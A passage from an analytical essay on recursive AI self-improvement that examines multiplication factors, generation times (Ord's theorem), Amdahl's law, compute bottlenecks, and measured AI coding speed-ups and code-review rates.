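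A simple count can give the wrong answer even if everyone agrees on what caused what. Suppose an improvement that speeds up AI research by 10% leads to three others, each worth 2%. By number, k is 3. By size, it is only 0.6, because the three together are worth 6%. If the pattern repeats, with every improvement leading to three that are each a fifth as large, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Number of improvements | Combined gain |
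|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 6% |
| 3 | 9 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 27 | 2.2% |

The number of improvements triples every round, but each round adds less in total than the one before. The percentage gains from all rounds add up to no more than 25%. A laboratory that reported its progress by counting accepted changes would seem to be having an intelligence explosion.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose half of all improvements lead nowhere and the other half each lead to one that is three times as large. Then k is 0.5 if we count improvements and 1.5 if we weight them by size. After five rounds, only one cascade in 32 is still going, but its latest gain is 243 times the first, so the average gain across all cascades keeps growing. In practice, a cascade can't triple its gains for long, but the example shows that an average can depend almost entirely on rare successes that a short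 study would miss.

It doesn't matter how finely we divide improvements, as long as we count causes and effects in the same units. If we split each discovery in the illustrative case into ten equal pieces, the field makes 200 pieces a year. Each piece allows 1% more experiments and yields 0.5% more discoveries. That is still one extra piece a year, so k is unchanged.

Finding a unit for measuring improvements is harder. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* points out that discoveries differ too much to have an obvious common unit. The best one is probably the percentage by which each discovery speeds up AI research, because that speedup carries forward to the next round.

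### Fade or explode

In 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that self-improvement would either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", his term for explosive growth. He wrote that Moore's law was exponential while people did the research, and that it would be odd if it stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes this passage and disputes part of his argument.

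If k stays constant, the threshold at 1 is sharp in the long run, as it is for the growth exponent p. But in AI research the long run may be very long. Fermi's k of 1.0006 was dramatic because a generation took a tenth of a second. Suppose one round of AI improvement takes three months, about Forethought's estimate for training a leading model:

| k | Rounds for improvements per round to double | Time at three months a round |
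|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 1,155 | 289 years |
| 1.01 | 70 | 17 years |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 1.8 years |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 5 months |
| 2 | 1 | 3 months |

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the comparison with fission on the If Anyone Builds It website, where they correctly explain that adding a little more uranium moves k smoothly past 1 and hugely changes the result without changing the underlying mechanism. In AI research, an equally small increase in k would have no visible effect within anyone's lifetime unless the rounds were also very short, which is why *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the length of a round as a key quantity. With longer rounds, people would notice a sudden change only if k quickly rose well past 1, and the fission comparison doesn't show that it would.

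Yudkowsky could reply that k is unlikely to be close to 1, since if it could be almost anything, few of the possible values are between 0.9 and 1.1. The economy is a hard case for this reply, because his combustion scenario describes decades of growth with k slightly above 1. He explains this by saying that people never reinvested their gains in better brains. He thinks a steady curve is much less surprising when the minds producing it stay roughly constant.

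Reactor operators use control rods to hold k at 1, and research may have a weaker mechanism that pushes it back towards 1. Rapid improvement uses up the easy ideas, which lowers k, while slower improvement gives people and new hardware time to replenish them, which raises it. This might keep k near 1 for years, or the correction might come too late to prevent a burst of rapid growth. Either way, a middle course is more likely than it would seem if k were treated as a number drawn at random.

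Friction in the research process is a reason to expect fading. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that adding more computing power and more agents will bring more loss and repetition. It draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. If this is right, k falls as the work scales up. But k could fall from 3 to 2 or from 1.2 to 0.8, and only the second drop would make the process fade. We can't tell which is closer to the truth just from knowing that friction exists.

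### Christiano's reply

A different objection is that k passes 1 without anything special happening. Christiano made it in 2022, in a comment under a post by Soares and Bensinger, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* He describes the view he disagrees with roughly as follows:

1. Early AI systems can improve some parts of their own design but not others.
2. They make rapid progress at first, then run into diminishing returns, because they have been relying on parts that people designed.
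3. A single innovation then lets AI improve enough of the design to push k above 1.
4. From then on, progress accelerates without human help and takes very little time compared with the research that led up to it.

Christiano expects k to be above 1 well before takeoff. Improving AI is one of many jobs people do, and he sees no reason for AI to become good at it much earlier than at the others. Within AI research, machines will take over some parts while people still add value in the rest. Progress will therefore be slow by takeoff standards but already accelerating, and one can forecast the takeoff from the pace of human-driven research. He still expects the acceleration to take years, not decades.

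He also gave a way to check this. He expects that by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and his median estimate is about a trillion dollars. If AI doubled the pace of AI research while having little economic effect elsewhere, that would be evidence against his view.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a related argument by comparing guns with nuclear weapons. The first guns were worse than crossbows and similar weapons, and they improved through many separate inventions. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a chain reaction won't start until several breakthroughs are in place. AI progress would jump when k passes 1 only if AI resembled nuclear weapons in this way. The essay argues that this needs its own justification, since an AI that speeds up research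 a little should come before one that speeds it up a lot. The early help also brings human-level AI sooner, so the gradual path isn't slower overall.

In his reply to Christiano, Soares largely accepted the point about self-improvement. He said it wasn't central to his disagreement, and guessed that he or Yudkowsky had earlier confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as whatever threshold humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. He still expects sudden jumps, but the evidence for them has to come from something other than k.

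Christiano's position on k seems stronger to me. A value slightly above 1 with long rounds looks like ordinary technological progress. But his position depends on AI continuing to have similar strengths to human researchers. If AI became exceptionally good at AI research while still mediocre at most other work, k could rise quickly, with little warning in the wider economy.

### Burtsev's model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns these ideas into an equation that allows for delays and for research getting harder. He measures ability at AI research by how much the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. With x for this ability, its rate of growth is

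dx/dt = b × f(x) × e^Φ

Here b is the baseline productivity of research, f(x) falls as the remaining problems get harder, and e^Φ is the multiple by which AI speeds up the work. Φ depends on how good AI was a short time ago, because an improvement takes time to reach the next system.

To find out whether a small gain grows or fades, Burtsev compares three quantities:

- a, the amount by which a small gain in ability would raise research productivity if all of it passed through
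- χ, the fraction that does pass through testing, training and deployment into the next system
- σ, the rate at which further progress gets harder as ability rises.

The result is a "reproduction number"

R = χa/σ

A small lead over the expected path grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. R can be read as k with improvements weighted by size. A lead causes further gains at a rate proportional to χa, and it wears off at a rate proportional to σ because whoever is ahead also faces harder problems. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the total gain that the lead causes before it disappears. In the growth equation with constant exponents and no delay, R equals the returns ratio r.

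R doesn't depend on the baseline productivity b. More money or more researchers speed up both the gains and the hardening, so they can make progress fast without making it self-amplifying. Conversely, R can be above 1 while progress still looks ordinary. The delay also limits the speed. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, a lead can't double in much less than ten months, however productive the research is.

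Burtsev then runs the model with x = 0 today and x = 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI. He assumes that f(x) = (1 − x)², so progress slows sharply near the limit. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Without feedback, the model reaches AGI after 24 years, a figure he chose to match expert surveys with a median date around 2050. The pass-through χ starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1, the delay is six months, and only a varies between the scenarios. The highest value of R in the table follows from his formulas:

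| Scenario | a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

In the smooth scaling scenario, R never comes close to 1, but feedback still brings AGI 2.7 years earlier and ASI 22 years earlier. It makes research about 24% faster by the time of AGI and 44% faster by the time of ASI, which saves many years over a stretch that would otherwise take 72.

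The weak supercritical case is more surprising because ASI arrives 71 years sooner than without feedback, even though R is above 1 only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, well before AGI. The pace of progress rises by less than 2% during that period, too little for anyone to notice. Crossing the threshold accounts for almost none of the 71 years. With a = 2.8, which keeps R just below 1 throughout, the same equations give about 13 years to AGI and 27 to ASI. Strong feedback brings the dates forward whether or not R ever passes 1, which supports Christiano's claim that the threshold isn't the important part.

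R matters more in the rapid transition, where it stays above 1 past both AGI and ASI and compresses 72 years into less than six months. It still eventually drops below 1, because the remaining problems become infinitely hard as x approaches 1. A new kind of architecture could move that limit and start another burst of improvement.

Burtsev also extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another, using the same mathematics as for tools and models but with laboratories in place of kinds of improvement. In one scenario, three organisations share results freely and sustain growth as a group, though none could alone. They go from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years with 20% less research effort than the reference case. Closed laboratories with stronger internal loops take 6.1 years. Rival blocs that put in 20% more effort but exchange ideas slowly reach AGI first, after 9 years, and then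 take another 4.4 years to reach ASI. An estimate of k from inside one company could therefore miss much of the feedback loop.

Burtsev treats hardware separately, as a cap on what developers can deploy, and assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that the supply grows by about a quarter each year. If the supply at the time of AGI is eight times what AGI needs, hardware doesn't delay the weak supercritical scenario. If the supply is twice what AGI needs, ASI takes longer to arrive, but R at any given level of ability is unchanged.

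None of these dates is a forecast, as Burtsev stresses. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ, and he chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour. The long baseline also inflates the savings. Without feedback, AGI and ASI are 72 years apart, so even weak feedback can save decades. If progress without feedback were much faster, the same feedback would save far fewer years.

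## How long each round takes and where a chain stops

We can't work out dates from the multiplication factor, k, without knowing how long each round takes. If k is 1.1, the number of improvements per round doubles in under two years when rounds take three months, and in about a week when they take a day. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calls the length of a round the generation time, a term also used in the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactors. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) argues that models of recursive self-improvement have neglected generation time, and that including it makes infinite growth much harder to achieve.

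### What continuous equations hide

In the growth equation dA/dt = cA^p, every gain in ability immediately raises the rate of progress, but real feedback has a delay. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its speaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation describes the feedback well enough. But a round of AI development might include designing a model and training it for months, and the new model can't contribute to further progress until it is finished.

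The delay matters most when growth is fast. Suppose ability starts at 1, p is 2, and a round takes one month. The continuous equation dA/dt = A² has the solution A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after exactly one month. Now suppose the system collects its gain only at the end of each month, so that A rises by A² each time:

| Months | Continuous equation | Monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
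| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 |
| 2 | | 6 |
| 3 | | 42 |
| 4 | | 1,806 |
| 5 | | 3.3 million |

The continuous equation reaches infinity at the moment the first improved system arrives. With monthly rounds, growth is still much faster than exponential, with the number of digits in the ability score roughly doubling every month, but ability is finite at every date. Larger gains can't change this, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite stretch of time and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length.

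A continuous equation, such as dA/dt = A log A, can also produce faster-than-exponential growth without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord suggests this might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. The standard equation can't produce this pattern, because it reaches infinity at a finite date whenever p is above 1.

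### Ord's theorem

To let rounds change in length, Ord writes T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the time each round takes, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ for the ability each one adds. He proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit.

If the round times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, so ability is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, ability stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and ability passes every level by then.

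Rounds of self-improvement can produce infinite growth by a fixed date only if their lengths add up to a finite total. Rounds that halve each time, starting from 1 year, take 2 years altogether. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they have no finite total.

Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other, which Ord illustrates with two extreme examples. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. Only the second process reaches infinity in a finite time. But if ability starts at 1, the first process raises it to a 620-digit number after about two years, whereas the second adds only about 69 in 50 years and takes about 101 years to reach infinity. In practice, the first process is much more dangerous, even though it never reaches infinity.

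### Two years, one year, six months

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case that meets both conditions. As in Chalmers's argument about speed, the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The rounds last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, for a total of 4 years.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, found that the total time stays finite even if speed grows quadratically instead of doubling each round. If generation n of the machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes 2 years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If generation n is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

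Now suppose no round can take less than a month, perhaps because it takes that long to build and test anything new:

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 | 2 |
| 36 months | 4 | 4 |
| 42 months | 8 | 8 |
| 46.5 months | 32 | 32 |
| 48 months | infinite | 64 |
| 60 months | | about 260,000 |

The one-month minimum for each round makes no difference for almost four years. After that, speed doubles every month, which is exponential growth at 24 times the original pace. Growth could stay faster than exponential if each round brought a larger gain than the last. If speed doubled in one month, quadrupled in the next and rose eightfold in the third, the doubling time would fall from 30 days to 15 and then to 10. It would keep falling towards zero, but speed would never become infinite, because each round would still take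 a month. Ord therefore warns against using the doubling time in place of the generation time.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the process that prints the finest features on chips. Better training methods take months to produce results. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects this loop to run out of gains quickly if the model stays the same. The coding-agent experiments, where gains usually shrank with the model fixed, are consistent with this.

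Ord thinks it plausible that ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, and that growth then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, ability would grow exponentially again, but much faster than before, until it levels off near some ceiling.

### What the theorem leaves open

Forethought considered the same obstacle in 2025 and thought it less serious. Suppose a training run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A developer could use part of that gain to train a model that would have needed ten times as much computation with the old algorithms, and the rest to finish in a third of the time. Forethought argues that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, run times could eventually approach zero. Long training runs would then probably delay a software explosion without preventing it.

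Ord's expectation of a minimum round length seems more realistic, since a new system needs some time to train and test. But a short minimum would still allow very fast growth. If each round makes a system 20% better, rounds of three months roughly double its ability in a year, while rounds of one week multiply it about 13,000-fold. Ord also points out that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. Research running ten times as fast would make a decade of progress each year.

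The theorem also classifies processes by what would happen if they went on forever, which no real process does. Measurements over a few years therefore can't show which kind of process is happening. For example, growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months could come from a process that reaches infinity at a finite date or from one that never does. If the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, ability after t months would be proportional to e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

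The theorem is also hard to apply to a company that runs many loops at once. The company may change its agents' tools every day, its training data every month and its chips every couple of years. Gains from a fast loop can accumulate while a slow one is still in progress, so it isn't obvious which generation time to use. Ord recommends that policymakers consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training by reinforcement learning.

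The meaning of infinite ability depends on the measure. The average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, which is impressive but possible. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. It could also go to infinity if a system became fully reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it remained poor at others. The choice between a measure and its logarithm doesn't matter here, because if one goes to infinity, so does the other. Ord's test therefore avoids part of the problem of scale that Chalmers conceded.

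The paper is recent and doesn't seem to have drawn a published reply yet.

### Amdahl's law

One reason to expect a floor on the length of a round is that AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose a round takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 of them. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the round takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast overall. If AI does its part instantly, the round still takes 10 days, which gives the tenfold limit in Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks.

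In general, if a share w of the work becomes m times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − w + w/m)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture. As m grows, the result approaches 1/(1 − w):

| Share of work that speeds up | That share 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

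*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train large language models by 1%. The gain came from speeding up a kernel, a small program that performs one frequent operation on the chips. The usually quoted figure is that AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster. If that is right, the kernel's running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%. For this to save 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time, so even making it instant would have saved only about 5%. On a three-month training run, the actual saving is less than a day.

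A slow task holds back a loop less if researchers can get round it by doing more of something else, a possibility that Amdahl's law leaves out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research tasks as partly able to replace one another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited computing power for them, the paper's formula and chosen degree of substitution allow research output to rise about 370-fold. With no substitution, the same formula gives Amdahl's tenfold limit.

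### Whether scarce computing power stops the software loop

A software explosion is an acceleration of AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. Laboratories use chips to run experiments, to run the AI systems that do research, and to train the next model, and Cunningham and colleagues treat each use as a possible bottleneck. Most of the dispute is about experiments, because a laboratory with millions of AI researchers might have far more ideas than it could test.

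Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, written s here. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use s percent more computing power per researcher. When s is 1 or more, adding researchers can raise research output without limit even if computing power stays fixed. When s is below 1, output has a cap. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, the usual formula puts the cap at 2^(s/(1−s)):

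| Elasticity s | Most that unlimited researchers can speed up progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The value 0.83 corresponds to the example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. The essay quotes and replies to Epoch AI's argument that if experiments and insight need each other, AI can accelerate software progress only until computing power runs short. How long this takes depends on how strongly experiments and insight need each other, and Epoch knew of no good estimate.

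Whitfill and Wu tried to produce one. In their model, if s is above 1, software progress explodes when the returns ratio is above 1, the same condition as in the growth equation. If s is below 1, it explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

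They collected wages, staff numbers, computing prices and training computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated computing power as the input, they estimated s at 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing power. When they instead counted experiments near the size of the leading models, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

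The estimates differ because models grew so much. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought more of it per researcher, as one would expect if it could replace labour. But experiments near the size of a leading model became more expensive, even relative to wages, and companies kept paying for them, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on how much computing power went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went to training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments near the size of leading models never changed, so the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong.

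One of Forethought's replies to the objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten experiments a year at the size of its leading model, and its software becomes twice as efficient. It can now run 20 experiments a year that match the old model's performance, but its leading model has improved by the same factor. If only experiments near the new leading model's size are informative, it can still run only ten a year.

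Another reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, experiments this small would allow a thousand times as many useful ones, but they wouldn't change whether progress can explode unless AI kept getting better at predicting large models from small ones.

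Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives a reason to doubt this. His team at the University of Chicago found that, roughly, the algorithms that improve large models most also take the most computing power to discover and test. If this holds generally, small experiments are least useful for finding the improvements that matter most.

Forethought also expects AI researchers to use experiments better. They could remove bugs before a run, stop it once the answer is clear, and analyse every result in depth. They could also focus on scaffolds and prompts, which need less computing power. Better experimental design seems more promising, since improvements to scaffolds alone have tended to level off.

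A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, objected to the formula both sides were using. The ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has varied by orders of magnitude. If neither input could do much without the other, one should have become a severe bottleneck at some point, but neither has. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, found this compelling and concluded that the cap is probably higher than thirtyfold. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the size of leading models.

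The dispute therefore depends largely on how much small experiments reveal about large models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that new experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. A company could, for example, give some research teams a tenth of their usual computing power and measure how much less they discover.

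*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deals with a different computing constraint, the chips that run the AI researchers. In its model, AI must both become more efficient and learn new tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. Each kind of improvement has its own returns ratio, and progress explodes only if both ratios are above 1.

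The paper estimates the ratio for capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the ratio for efficiency at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Software progress explodes in 49% of its simulations. The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Software progress explodes in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, compared with 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest. But the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and for training, so the 49% doesn't address Epoch's objection. Including those shortages could only make an explosion less likely.

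### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert predicts that self-improvement will be "lossy". In a March 2026 essay in his newsletter *Interconnects*, he writes that a runaway process requires that AI can keep improving itself, that each model brings a larger improvement than the last, and that the loop does not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three.

Lambert's first concern is that AI is good at improving a single score, while building a leading model means balancing many at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He compares current hopes with the excitement during his doctorate (2017–2022) about automated machine learning, which used programs to search for better model designs but never changed his job.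 Today's agents are far more general than those programs, so the comparison is only weak evidence about them.

Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents can work productively on one problem. A researcher can gain a lot from running three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He applies Amdahl's law, treating the best researchers' judgement and the time experiments take as the parts that don't speed up.

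The limit on assigning tasks would disappear if AI could choose good tasks itself. Lambert expects models to run into the same problem, but he gives little evidence that they would find it as hard as people do. The repetition is harder to dismiss. It means a low λ in the growth equation, so doubling the number of agents produces much less than twice the progress.

The remaining friction is in how companies allocate scarce chips. Lambert doubts that they would give billions of dollars' worth to AI agents working alone, though he concedes that this isn't a substantial friction by itself. It would also weaken if agents began to get better results per chip than human teams.

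In an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert suggests a way to check his view. If more research quickly produced much better AI, companies would put chips into research ahead of serving customers, so a falling share of computing power for research would count against a runaway process. The test is imperfect because a company may need to serve customers to pay for its next chips.

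Lambert concludes that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but the frictions he describes don't fully support this. Amdahl's law limits how many times faster research can go, but an exponential trend that runs five times as fast is still exponential. To make progress linear, the frictions would have to keep growing as AI improves. The complexity brake might have that effect, but Lambert doesn't measure its strength. He also allows that AI could soon replace most remote workers without a fast takeoff, so even his slower path involves very large changes.

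### How far software could improve

Even a loop that gets past every bottleneck eventually runs out of improvements. Ord lists several limits that could stop it. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best neural network may fall well short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information about some skills, especially those that people can't easily put into words. Progress could also stop before reaching any of these limits because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. For a loop that improves only software, the limits of algorithms and data seem likely to matter first.

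This makes it risky to assume that an intelligence explosion would end in a nearly perfect mind. The level it reaches might also depend on its starting point, so two companies that begin with different kinds of AI could plateau at very different levels.

The main evidence for a distant ceiling is Forethought's comparison with the human brain, which learns with far less computation than neural networks do. The comparison doesn't show whether neural networks on today's chips could become as efficient or how far they could surpass human ability.

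In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They measure a year of progress by the recent rate of total progress, which includes gains from additional computing power, although in the explosion all the progress would have to come from software.

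Forethought estimates that AI software has recently doubled in efficiency roughly every six months. At that rate, software would improve 64-fold in three years and about a millionfold in ten. It would have to improve by more than this to match three or ten years of AI progress as Davidson and Houlden count them, because it would also have to replace the gains from growth in computing power.

The room left for improvement also depends on when AI takes over the research. Human researchers are using up improvements in the meantime, so the returns ratio may have fallen further if AI takes over later. Forethought therefore thinks a software explosion is more likely the sooner AI can do all AI research.

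## Measured speed-ups: how much of a gain reaches the next AI system

AI companies already use AI for much of their own work, though it cannot yet do all of their research. Most measurements show how much faster one part of that work has become, usually writing code. Whether this gain helps to build a better AI system depends on its pass-through, the share of a gain at one stage of research that reaches the next. If AI doubles a laboratory's code output, a 100% gain, and the number of useful experiments then rises by 20%, the pass-through from code to experiments is 20%.

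### One speed-up or a chain of them

A one-time speed-up raises the rate of progress once. In a chain, the rate keeps rising because earlier gains help to produce later ones. The two can look alike for quite a while. Suppose that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months. In one laboratory, a new coding tool makes research 50% faster and nothing else changes, so each doubling now takes four months. In another, every doubling makes research 25% faster than before, so each takes 80% as long as the last:

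| Doubling | One-time speed-up | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| First | month 4.0 | month 4.8 |
| Second | month 8.0 | month 8.6 |
| Third | month 12.0 | month 11.7 |
| Fifth | month 20.0 | month 16.1 |
| Eighth | month 32.0 | month 20.0 |

For the first year, the two laboratories are within a month of each other. After 20 months, software has become 32 times as efficient in the first and 256 times as efficient in the second. Even a lasting doubling of research speed wouldn't show that gains were chaining. The earlier gains would have to make research speed up again.

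Cunningham and colleagues build that condition into their definition of "self-sustaining acceleration", which requires progress to speed up as the technology improves while outside inputs, such as staff and chips, stay fixed. These inputs have been growing very fast at the leading companies, so no public record of AI progress meets the condition directly.

With inputs fixed, the three models would predict different patterns of growth. Under proportional progress, the percentage growth rate would be constant. Under the ladder model, growth could continue normally and then stop, probably after the number of failed attempts rose. It might restart when people or new hardware helped the system past the difficult step. Under the domino model, improvements would come in bursts, researchers could trace later improvements back to earlier ones, and a small first improvement could start a large burst.

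We can't currently distinguish the ladder model from the domino model using a chart of overall capability. Each new AI system combines many changes, so a burst of progress in one project and a stall in another may average out to a smooth line. Growing supplies of chips also help systems get past steps where they might otherwise have stopped. Records of individual improvements would be much more useful, especially if they included failed attempts and what each success led to, but companies mostly publish totals.

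### From code written to software released

The newest evidence is about code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) tracks pull requests at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase that colleagues can read before anyone merges it. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traceable use of AI to write the code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no such trace, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower.

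This gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts produce most of it. Among the accounts the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Less review lets code through faster, but fixing unnoticed faults later may use up some of the time saved.

People seem to take slightly longer to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-generated.

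*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at a mid-sized software firm over 28 months. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Using records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month.

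Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers' preferred estimate attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two alternative methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The firm was also unusually favourable to AI use, with no limits on spending per person, so they regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

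Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising, so most of the gain came after adoption. A chain of gains would produce a rising curve, but so would people getting better at using a tool, or better tools arriving from outside. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of three new Claude models and couldn't. A made-up release date in August 2025, a month without a launch, showed as large an effect as the real ones. If researchers can't detect the effect of a better model in such detailed records, they are unlikely to find it in a company's yearly totals.

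Much of the added work fell on code reviewers. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't reverse merged changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate wouldn't reveal code that works today and is hard to build on next year.

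A human bottleneck may ease when people hand the slow step to AI as well. Measurements taken while people still do most of the reviewing could therefore underestimate pass-through at a laboratory that automates reviewing, provided the automated reviews are good enough.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured a longer sequence of stages. They combined Microsoft's data on AI use with public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The combined data covered more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have used AI privately. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI.

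They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. With all three, output rose as follows:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
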